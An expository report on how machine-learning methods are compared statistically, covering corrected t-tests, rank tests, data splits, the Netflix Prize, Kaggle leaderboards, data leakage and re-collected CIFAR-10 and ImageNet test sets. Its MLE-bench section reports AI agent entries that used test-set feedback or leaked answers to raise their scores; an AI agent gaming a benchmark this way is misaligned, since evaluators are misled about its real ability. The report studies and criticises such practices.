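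The common remedy is to put in a plausible value for the correlation. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, noted that most significance tests in the field ignored the variability that comes from the choice of training set. Their correction amounts to setting $\rho$ equal to the fraction of rows used for testing. The ratio of the two expressions above then becomes $1/k + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the corrected statistic is

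$$t_{\text{corr}} = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{k} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

Suppose that method A beats method B by an average of 1 percentage point over ten folds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The usual test gives $t = 1/(1.2 \times 0.316) \approx 2.6$. With nine degrees of freedom, anything above 2.26 is significant at the 5% level, so the paper would report a significant improvement (p ≈ 0.03). In ten-fold cross-validation the test set is one ninth the size of the training set. The corrected value is

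$$t_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{1.2\sqrt{0.1 + 0.111}} \approx 1.8,$$

and the significance has disappeared (p ≈ 0.10).

The correction is still a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured $\rho$ for the two methods in question. The working-paper summary of *Inference for the Generalization Error* reports simulations in which the existing tests tended to find too many false differences. The new tests did not, and they were still good at detecting real ones. Readers of benchmark papers therefore have reason to distrust a t-test over ten folds whose p-value is only a little below 0.05.

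The corrected t-test compares two learning methods, which would have produced different models from different training rows, whereas a row-by-row comparison covers only the two finished models.

### Ranks across datasets

With a whole suite, researchers can avoid the problem of overlapping folds by treating each dataset as a single observation. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) shows how to do this. Demšar reviewed five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning and found that researchers who tested for significance relied almost entirely on t-tests between pairs of methods. Seven methods make 21 pairs, and at the 5% level about one of the 21 tests will find a difference even if all seven are equally good.

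Averaging scores over datasets is no better, in his view. An accuracy of 80% may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, and a single extreme result can outweigh many ordinary ones. Demšar therefore ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best and shared ranks for ties, and averages the ranks. His example compares four versions of C4.5, a decision tree program, by AUC on 14 datasets. One version keeps the program's two settings, *m* and *cf*, at fixed values, two others tune one of them each, and the last tunes both. Five of the datasets show the principle, with ranks in parentheses:

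| Version | adult (sample) | breast cancer | iris | lymphography | mushroom | Average rank, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.763 (4) | 0.599 (1) | 0.936 (1) | 0.775 (4) | 1.000 (2.5) | **3.143** |
| Tuned *m* | 0.768 (3) | 0.591 (2) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.838 (3) | 1.000 (2.5) | **2.000** |
| Tuned *cf* | 0.771 (2) | 0.590 (3) | 0.916 (4) | 0.866 (2) | 1.000 (2.5) | **2.893** |
| Tuned both | 0.798 (1) | 0.569 (4) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.875 (1) | 1.000 (2.5) | **1.964** |

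If the four versions were equally good, each would have an average rank near 2.5. The Friedman test measures how far the average ranks $R_j$ of $M$ methods on $N$ datasets depart from that:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{M(M+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{M(M+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

Here it comes to 9.28, which Demšar converts to a more accurate statistic, 3.69. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 2.85, so the four versions are not all equally good.

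To find out which ones differ, he uses the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ comes from a table and is 2.569 for four methods at the 5% level. With 14 datasets the critical difference is 1.25. The best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so the test finds no significant pair, even though the Friedman test has just established that some difference exists. At the 10% level the critical difference is 1.12, and the untuned version is significantly worse than two of the others.

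Demšar points out that the Nemenyi test is less sensitive because it adjusts for comparing every method with every other. A researcher who decided beforehand to compare each tuned version only with the untuned one can use a critical difference of 1.16, and tuning both settings is then a significant improvement at the 5% level. The conclusion therefore depends on which comparisons the researcher planned before seeing the results, and a table of scores does not include that information.

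The critical difference shrinks with more datasets, and for four methods it falls to 0.55 on the 72 tasks of CC18. That calculation assumes the datasets are independent, but six of them are versions of the same digits. Counting those six as one dataset and the six software-defect tasks as another leaves 62 datasets and raises the critical difference to 0.60. The correction is small, but other datasets may be related in less obvious ways.

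Ranks also don't show the size of each win. On the "voting" dataset, two of the versions Demšar compares have a printed AUC of 0.975, but one ranks second and the other third because they differ in later decimal places. That difference counts as much as a ten-point gap would. Gijsbers and colleagues, who use Demšar's method for the AutoML Benchmark, therefore add plots of scores scaled so that a random forest gets 0 and the best system on each task gets 1.

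A more serious objection to tests based on average ranks, raised by Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), is that the result for two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. If A and B each beat the other on 10 of 20 datasets, they have the same average rank when compared alone. Suppose three more methods are added that come between A and B wherever A wins, and behind both wherever B wins. A's ranks are then 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, and B's are 5 and 1, with an average of 3. The critical difference for five methods on 20 datasets is 1.36, so A is now "significantly better" than B, although neither method has changed. A new entry on a public leaderboard could therefore create or remove a significant difference between two old ones. Testing A against B alone avoids this. For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences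 more weight.

Oh examined how meaningful a higher average score is in practice, using ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech, tables and time series. For each pair among the top 20 models (14 for time series), the model with the better mean had to pass three checks: win on more than 60% of the tasks, lead by more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, and keep its lead when up to 20% of the tasks were removed. Across all ten leaderboards, more than half of the pairs failed at least one check. On the three leaderboards for tabular data, 58 to 61% failed.

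Oh also found that the failure rate on a language benchmark was about the same with 7 tasks as with 57, and concluded that adding tasks does not solve the problem. This is partly because the checks all use proportions. A model that wins on 55% of tasks fails whether there are 20 tasks or 1,000, although 1,000 tasks give much stronger evidence that it wins more often than it loses. But adding tasks cannot turn a model that is better on average into one that is better on nearly every task. A paper can easily make this difference clear by reporting the number of wins next to the mean.

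### Standard splits, random splits and new data

All these tests treat the split as fixed. Many language-processing researchers have for years used one "standard split" of each dataset, with a single test set. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) asked whether the resulting rankings would hold on a different split. They chose part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and selected nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each presented as the best of its time. Three would not compile or run properly. They trained and tested the other six on the standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled text.

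The published ranking held up. Accuracy rose from 96.46% for the oldest tagger to 97.74% for the newest, and every difference between two taggers was significant. Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 new random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and repeated everything. They did the same with OntoNotes, a version of much of the same text with more consistent labels. The table gives the number of splits, out of 20, in which the newer tagger was significantly better than the one before it:

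| Comparison | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 20 | 20 |

One of the five steps in the ranking thus failed almost completely. Stanford had beaten LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, and Gorman and Bedrick conclude that such a result is "overfit to the standard split". On the Penn Treebank, the evidence for this is weaker than the 1 in 20 makes it look, because they divided the 5% threshold among the 20 splits, so each test had to meet a much stricter standard than the original one. Stanford did worse than LAPOS in only two of the 20 Penn Treebank splits, but in 14 on OntoNotes, a real reversal. The other four steps held up well, apart from LAPOS over Collins on OntoNotes, so the study mainly casts doubt on small gaps,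 here about a tenth of a percentage point.

Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits, which Gorman and Bedrick attribute to shuffling individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set, whereas shuffling spreads an article's sentences over both sets. The curators of OpenML100 excluded whole datasets because of the same problem with grouped samples.

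Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits also overestimate performance. For seven language tasks, they compared results on random splits with those on new samples from similar sources, such as another news agency's articles or the next day's tweets. Performance was worse on the new samples in all seven tasks. In tagging, the model made 96.2% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits and 92.7% fewer on new articles. In a test of whether a model can detect two swapped words in a sentence, the reduction in errors fell from 80.8% to 45.0%.

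The drop can also change the ranking of methods, because it doesn't always affect them equally. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the final layer of their tagger, the simpler version did worse than the original on random splits (95.2% against 96.2%) but significantly better on the new articles (93.0% against 92.7%). Drawing more random splits from the old articles will keep favouring the original version, even though it does worse on the new ones.

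They also tried deliberately hard splits, which either put all the longest sentences in the test set or made the test sentences as different as possible from the training sentences. On four of the seven tasks, models did better even on the second kind of split than on the new samples. They recommend collecting several independent test sets, and using deliberately biased splits only when that is impossible.

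The two papers are compatible. Repeating random splits shows whether a ranking depends on one particular split, while new samples show whether it holds for data from another source. The ten random folds of an OpenML task partly address Gorman and Bedrick's concern, although everyone uses the same ten. The folds don't address the concern of Søgaard and colleagues, because all the rows come from one dataset.

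### Repeated cross-validation for small datasets

Chemists who predict molecular properties have recently tried to agree on a protocol for comparing methods. Their datasets are small and noisy, so adding or removing a few molecules can reverse a comparison. *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025) recommends 5×5 cross-validation for datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules. This means repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, with new folds each time, which gives 25 scores per method.

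The scheme is a compromise between a single split, which gives one score and no idea of its variability, and many folds, which give many scores but from nearly identical training sets. An older proposal by Dietterich, 5×2 cross-validation, splits the data in half five times and trains on each half in turn. The two training sets in each repeat share no rows, but there are only ten scores, and each model learns from just half the data.

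Ash and colleagues call the 25 scores "sufficiently independent" for statistical testing, which is doubtful. Two training sets from the same repeat share three quarters of their rows, and two from different repeats share 80% on average. If the mean difference is again 1 point and the standard deviation 1.2, a t-test that treats the 25 differences as independent gives $t$ = 4.2, which looks highly significant. Nadeau and Bengio's correction, with the test set now a quarter the size of the training set, reduces $t$ to 1.5, which is not significant. The repeats make the average less dependent on one lucky split, but they add no new molecules, so they should not make anyone much more confident about how the methods would compare on another dataset.

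They also leave open how to divide the data in each repeat. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*, describe several alternatives to random splits. A scaffold split reduces each molecule to a core, made up of its rings and the links between them, and puts all molecules with the same core in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested on unfamiliar structures. A researcher can repeat such a split by assigning the cores differently each time. A time-based split might use compounds tested from January to September for training and those from October to December for testing, which comes closer to how a drug company would use the model. Because the compounds have only one chronological order, a researcher can move the cut-off date but cannot reshuffle the data 25 times.

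## The Netflix Prize and Kaggle: scoring on hidden labels

On OpenML, anyone can look at the test labels. A competition organiser can instead hand out the test rows without labels, collect predictions and compute the scores.

This practice goes back to the speech and text evaluations that DARPA began funding in the late 1980s. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran many of them. In speech recognition, NIST sent every laboratory the same new recordings without transcripts and used one program to score the transcripts the laboratories returned. Each laboratory got few scores on any set of recordings, so it had little chance to adapt its system to them. Web competitions removed that protection because thousands of entrants could upload predictions for the same test rows for months or years.

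### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% better than its own system, Cinematch. The ratings were whole numbers from one to five stars. Netflix set aside the most recent ratings of each customer, up to nine, and divided them at random into three parts, named probe, quiz and test:

| Part | Number of ratings | What the teams saw |
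|---|---|---|
| Training data, including the probe set | 100,480,507 | all the ratings |
| Probe set alone | 1,408,395 | all the ratings |
| Quiz set | about 1.4 million | only their RMSE |
| Test set | about 1.4 million | nothing |

The probe set let teams test their models locally on ratings of the same kind as the hidden ones. For an official score, a team had to upload predictions for all 2.8 million quiz and test ratings, without knowing which were which. The server computed the RMSE on each half, rounded it to four decimals and displayed only the quiz figure on a public leaderboard. The rules Netflix (2006) published in the first weeks allowed one upload a week, but Sill (2010), a contestant, recalls in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* that teams could later upload once a day.

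According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, a program that predicts each film's average rating has an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. The prize required a test RMSE of at most 0.8572, which is 90% of Cinematch's. Since the teams could see only quiz scores, they aimed for 0.8563, which is 90% of Cinematch's quiz score.

Netflix guarded against adaptive overfitting by keeping the test scores to itself. A team that sees a score after every upload will keep the changes that improve it, but some of those changes help only on the ratings in the quiz set. In *How to Design a Contest*, a commentary written as the contest ended, Trick singled out the second, never-reported test set as a good design decision.

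The quiz scores contained more information than one might expect. Let $x_i$ be a team's predictions in upload $i$, let $y$ be the true ratings, and let a bar denote an average over the quiz set. Expanding the square in the definition of RMSE gives

$$\overline{x_i y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\overline{x_i^2} + \overline{y^2} - \text{RMSE}_i^2\right).$$

The team can estimate $\overline{x_i^2}$ from its own predictions, because the quiz set is a random half of the rows it predicted. It can work out $\overline{y^2}$ from two uploads that each predict one constant for every row. It can then solve for the remaining term, $\overline{x_i y}$, which is the information about the true ratings that linear regression requires. A team with 50 models could therefore calculate the weights that blend them best on the quiz set without seeing any quiz ratings. Teams won by blending models, and the first annual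 progress prize went to a blend of more than 100.

On 26 June 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three leading teams, scored 0.8558 on the quiz set, which under the rules gave everyone else 30 days to respond. Many of the rivals, including Sill, joined forces as The Ensemble, a team of about 30 people with thousands of models. When the contest closed, The Ensemble led the public leaderboard by 0.8553 to 0.8554. Both teams scored 0.8567 on the test set, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had uploaded its predictions 20 minutes earlier.

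Sill worried before the result that feedback from the quiz set had subtly influenced his team's work. The published figures allow a rough check. The two finalists did worse on the test set than on the quiz set, by 0.0014 and 0.0013. Cinematch also did worse, by 0.0011, although nobody had tuned it to the quiz scores, so most of the drop probably came from a slightly harder test set. That leaves 0.0002 to 0.0003 for adaptive overfitting after almost three years, which is far less than the 0.0958 improvement over Cinematch but more than the 0.0001 that separated the teams on the leaderboard.

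When Netflix announced the winner, it said it would publish the hidden ratings. Publishing them lets researchers analyse the results but prevents anyone from running another hidden-label contest on the same ratings.

### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that has hosted prediction contests since 2010, adopted the same design. It uses one part of the hidden labels to compute scores for the public leaderboard during the contest, and the rest for the private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking. In a contest on predicting the quality of photographs, for example, 200 teams made 1,830 uploads. Kaggle scored them on 3,600 test rows for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one.

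The private leaderboard protects the final ranking but not the public scores, which participants use for months to decide what to try next. Kaggle limits uploads, often to five a day, and rounds the scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) asked how inaccurate a public score can become under such rules, and whether a better scoring rule exists.

### How much a displayed score gives away

Suppose a contest has 10,000 test rows, each with two possible labels, and displays accuracy to five decimals. A participant can find a row's true label by changing that one answer, uploading the file again and seeing whether the accuracy rises or falls by 0.0001. A thousand such uploads reveal a thousand labels without teaching the participant anything about the problem.

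An honest participant who prepares all $k$ sets of predictions before seeing any score has no such opportunity. Each score is then an ordinary sample average. The probability that at least one of the $k$ accuracies is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 uploads, this falls to 5% when $\varepsilon$ is 2.3 percentage points. Ignoring constants, the error is on the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, here about 3 points. Ten times as many uploads would barely change it, because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

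The bound fails once a participant uses earlier scores to choose the next upload. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no data at all:

1. Upload $k$ files of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep those with an accuracy of at least 50%.
3. For each row, submit the answer that most of the kept files give.

With 10,000 rows, the accuracy of a random file typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. The roughly 500 files kept in step 2 are on average 0.4 percentage points better than chance. A majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final file gets about 57% of the public rows right, though it still gets 50% on all other rows.

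The error in this adaptive case grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 32 points for 1,000 uploads and 10,000 rows. That figure leaves out the constant, and the attack actually gains about 7 points. The main difference from the honest case is how fast the error grows, since a hundred times as many uploads increases $\sqrt{k/n}$ tenfold, until the public score is worthless. A contest with 1,000 uploads would need about 1.4 million test rows to bring $\sqrt{k/n}$ down to the 3 points of the honest case. The Netflix quiz set was that large, which may help explain why its scores held up well.

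### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to display less. Their scoring rule, the Ladder, compares each new upload with the participant's best displayed score. Let $e_t$ be the error rate of upload $t$ on the public labels, $R_{t-1}$ the error rate currently on display, and $\eta$ a fixed step. Then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} e_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } e_t < R_{t-1} - \eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

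A participant who changes one answer now sees the same score as before and learns almost nothing.

The proof rests on counting what a participant could possibly see. The displayed error rate starts at 1 at most and has to fall by about $\eta$ each time, so it can change only about $1/\eta$ times. This limits the number of different histories that the leaderboard can display. Since each upload depends only on the history so far, it also limits the number of files that the participant could ever upload under a given strategy. Blum and Hardt then apply the bound for predictions fixed in advance to all those files at once. A smaller step gives finer scores but allows more histories. With the best compromise, the displayed score stays close to the true error rate of the participant's best upload so far, with an error of the order

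$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 10,000 rows and 1,000 uploads this is about 12 points, again without the constant, which is too weak a guarantee to justify a contest on its own. But it weakens slowly as uploads increase. At a million uploads it is still only 13 points, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ has passed 100 points and is meaningless as a bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring rule can guarantee an error of a smaller order than $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, which leaves a gap between the best known guarantee and this limit.

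An organiser does not know which step to choose, so a second version of the Ladder sets it from the data. A new upload must improve on the old best by more than the standard error of the row-by-row difference between the two. Blum and Hardt tested this version against their own attack, with 4,000 public labels. Under Kaggle's rule the public score became far too good, while under the Ladder the bias stayed small. They then rescored the 1,785 valid uploads from the photo contest. Only two teams in the private top ten changed places, the sixth and the eighth. The Ladder therefore did little harm to honest participants in that contest, though there was also little overfitting to prevent.

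A participant can get around the Ladder by opening many accounts, since each starts a new history. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What happened in real competitions

The worst case assumes a participant who sets out to extract the labels. To find out what ordinary participants do, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private scores in over 100 Kaggle competitions. Participants who had adapted to the public labels would have systematically better public scores than private ones. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting across different kinds of data, measures and models.

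Blum and Hardt had already suggested why. A participant who checks the leaderboard only to see whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. Kaggle's upload limits must help too, so the finding doesn't show that unlimited scoring would be safe.

There were exceptions, and one reviewer in the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews noted that the study mentions small test sets as a possible reason, as the theory would predict. The same reviewer asked whether participants ranked in the same order on both leaderboards, which is a stricter test because a shift too small to matter for science can still decide who wins. In the photo contest, only two of the nine entries behind the public leader differed from it significantly on the private labels. Roelofs and colleagues compared two parts of the same test data, so their result doesn't show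 how the models would do on newly collected data. Researchers have studied that question with new test sets for ImageNet.

The best-known violation of an upload limit also involved ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its annual contest kept the test labels on a server and allowed each team two submissions a week. According to the organisers (ImageNet, 2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of them within five days in March.

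The organisers said the team could have used test scores to pick the best of many nearly identical networks, and could have used the test data to choose its next research steps. They called the first advantage small but potentially significant, and a calculation supports this. On 100,000 test images, the measured error rate of a network that is wrong 5% of the time has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good networks with independent mistakes would look about 0.2 points better than it is. Nearly identical networks make mostly the same mistakes, so picking the best of them would gain less.

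Nobody has established how much the team gained. The organisers concluded only that its results were not directly comparable with others', and they asked Baidu to submit nothing for 12 months. The team apologised for exceeding the limit. The episode is compatible with the Kaggle study, in which most participants kept to the rules, but it shows that a limit per account protects a test set only if the organiser knows who owns the accounts.

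### Answers hidden in the inputs

Hiding the labels also doesn't remove clues to them from the inputs, which every participant receives. In 2008 the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, asked participants to detect breast cancer in X-ray images. Siemens supplied training data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 numbers. The files also contained a patient number, which should have been unrelated to whether the patient had cancer.

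Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, the report of the winning team, found that the numbers fell into separate ranges with very different rates of cancer:

| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

In the highest range of the training data, 18 of the 21 patients with numbers below 4,870,000 had cancer, and everyone above that threshold was healthy. The pattern also held in the test data.

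One task was to rank the suspicious spots, and the patient number raised the team's score only from 0.0834 to 0.0882. The other task was to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy, and a single cancer patient on the list meant disqualification. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the patient number, but got to around 1,100 in the training data with it. The team submitted a list of 1,020 test patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whose images to skip would be relying on how it had assigned patient numbers.

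Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the ranges reflected different sources of data, and the organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. If the images from each source looked slightly different, a model could recognise the source from the images alone. To test this, the team tried to predict a patient's range from the 117 measurements, using only the harmless spots. They could identify the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the numbers above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75. They concluded that all participants had probably benefited without knowing it, and that all the reported results were likely inflated.

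The same researchers won another medical contest that year, and *Medical Data Mining*, by Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, discusses leakage in both. Sometimes participants can find the actual labels elsewhere. In a Kaggle contest on predicting missing links in an anonymous social network, the winning team worked out that the network came from the photo site Flickr, identified its members and looked up the links.

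### MLE-bench: old competitions as a test for AI agents

Old Kaggle competitions are now also used to test how well AI agents can do machine learning engineering. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 of them. In each, an agent has to read the task, write code, train models and submit a file of predictions. The agent gets a medal if its score would have earned one on the competition's private leaderboard. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. The main metric is the percentage of attempts that get any medal.

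Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a contest has ended, so in most cases Chan and colleagues had to make a new test set out of the published training data, usually 10% of it. The agents are therefore competing with people who took a different test under different conditions:

| | Human entrants | Agents in MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows | the original hidden ones | usually taken from the old training data |
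| Training rows | all | usually 90% |
| Time | often weeks or months | 24 hours in the standard setup |
| Feedback | often up to five public scores a day | only whether the file is valid |
| Methods | those known at the time | those known today |

Some of these differences favour the people and others the agents, and nobody has measured the total effect. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets, and they expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average". This is doubtful for single competitions. The new test set for one competition, on finding structures in kidney tissue, has three images. In three others, the top score and the median are so close that a slightly easier test set could turn an average result into a medal.

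The labels are no longer secret either, because they were part of the published training data. The winners' methods are also online, so a language model may have seen both before the test. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-4o by rewriting the task descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. The model won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions. They caution that this result may not hold for later models.

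*The FM Agent* (2025) took the agent's high medal rate as a sign that it can outperform most human machine learning researchers on some complex tasks. But medals compare the agent with Kaggle entrants, many of whom are students taking part for practice, so they are weaker evidence of how it compares with researchers. Even the comparison with entrants depends on the two test sets being equally hard.

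Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. The best agent in the original paper, OpenAI's o1-preview running in a program that made it keep improving its code, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. By February 2026, the best result without a leakage warning on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, the project's code repository, was 61.33%. Two agents, both built mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, shared this score. Two other entries scored higher, at 62.66% and 77.78%, but both carried warnings for known leakage.

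Four of the 75 tasks have inputs that reveal the answers. In one, the agent must predict whether someone who asked for a free pizza on an internet forum received one, and one column contains the giver's name, if known. In the kidney competition, files supplied with the test images make it trivial to get a nearly perfect score. Rebuilding the splits may have caused some of these leaks, since files that are harmless alongside training images can contain the answers once those images become test images. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version to avoid invalidating existing results. The four tasks can add at most 5.3 percentage points to the overall score, so they cannot explain a rise of 44 points.

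Feedback from the test labels could raise scores much more. MLE-bench doesn't keep the labels on a private server. Anyone can download the data and the scoring code, so a developer can let an agent try many solutions, score each on the test set and submit the best. In the original paper, o1-preview's result doubled from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition and a medal on any attempt counted. Picking the best of eight attempts by their test scores would have the same effect.

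By May 2026 the leaderboard's maintainers had moved the 77.78% entry, from an agent named Disarray, to a separate table because it had used such feedback. A commenter who read the published code of other agents reported that at least two on the main leaderboard had done the same. Seven of the top ten entries on the February leaderboard had no published code, so readers can't check them. OpenAI stopped accepting submissions on 24 April, and new entries now had to include a declaration that the agent received no signals from the test set.

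One developer, warlockee (2026), posted a result anyway. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* reported medals in 20 of 22 competitions for an agent named Orze, in a single run and without test-set feedback. Disarray had the same 90.91% on the benchmark's 22 easiest tasks. But Orze's list replaces one of those tasks, on New York taxi fares, with a competition about a spaceship, so the two percentages come from different sets of tasks.

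## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: what newly collected test sets showed

Kaggle's private labels show whether participants have fitted their models to the public ones. Researchers had no such check on the scores they published for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used image collections of the 2010s. CIFAR-10, from 2009, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The usual version of ImageNet, from 2012, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its official test labels are secret, but most papers report accuracy on 50,000 validation images with public labels, and researchers also used these images to choose model designs and settings. After almost ten years of this, the newest models might have owed their lead to peculiarities of those images.

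In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by collecting new images the same way as the old ones and running existing models on them.

### Rebuilding the test sets

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of Tiny Images, a collection of search-engine results for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword, because the mix of keywords within a class affects how hard the class is. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". They then drew unused images from Tiny Images in the same proportions. One author selected about 9,000 candidates, as students had done for the original dataset, and a second checked the selections, as the original researchers had. They sampled 2,000 of the images that passed, replacing any that nearly duplicated an original image.

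For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the source of almost all the validation images. Like ImageNet's makers, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and marked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who marked an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original validation images, so the researchers could choose ten new images per class whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

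They tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 66 on ImageNet, and all of them did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
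| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

By Recht and colleagues' estimate, the loss on ImageNet equals about five years of progress. The rankings, however, hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the top four models kept their order, and no model moved by more than four places. Straight lines fit the results well:

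$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69\cdot\text{old} - 72.7\%, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11\cdot\text{old} - 20.2\%.$$

### Overfitted models or harder images?

Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the error rates it would have on unlimited images from the old and the new source. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling luck}}.$$

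Sampling luck is too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 images determine an accuracy to within about one percentage point. Results from a single model can't separate the other two explanations, adaptive overfitting and harder images, but results from a decade of models can, because newer models have been through more rounds of tuning on the same images. If adaptive overfitting caused the drop, the newer models' gains should shrink or disappear on new images. If the new images are harder, all models should do worse and the newer ones should stay ahead.

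Recht and colleagues found that each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. They concluded that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the lower accuracy on the new images, and that newer models were also more robust to the change of images.

The conclusion about robustness is doubtful, because a harder test set can produce a slope above 1 by itself. Recht and colleagues' own illustrative model shows how. Suppose that a model with skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy is

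$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Raising the average difficulty subtracts the same amount inside the brackets for every model. Subtracting 0.45 turns accuracies of 98.4%, 93.0% and 83.3% into 95.5%, 84.8% and 69.7%, close to the measured 95.5%, 84.9% and 67.9%. The best models lose least because they start near 100%. There could therefore be a little adaptive overfitting even with a slope above 1, but not enough to make a decade of progress illusory.

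Another of their experiments tests adaptive overfitting more directly. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set, adding the official test images to the training data. A VGG network that scored 93.6% on the official test images scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts. If its designers had fitted it to the official test images, it should have done worse on the others. Two newer networks also did no worse. The control isn't perfect, because developers had worked with the training images too, but it suggests that the fall to about 85% came almost entirely from the new images.

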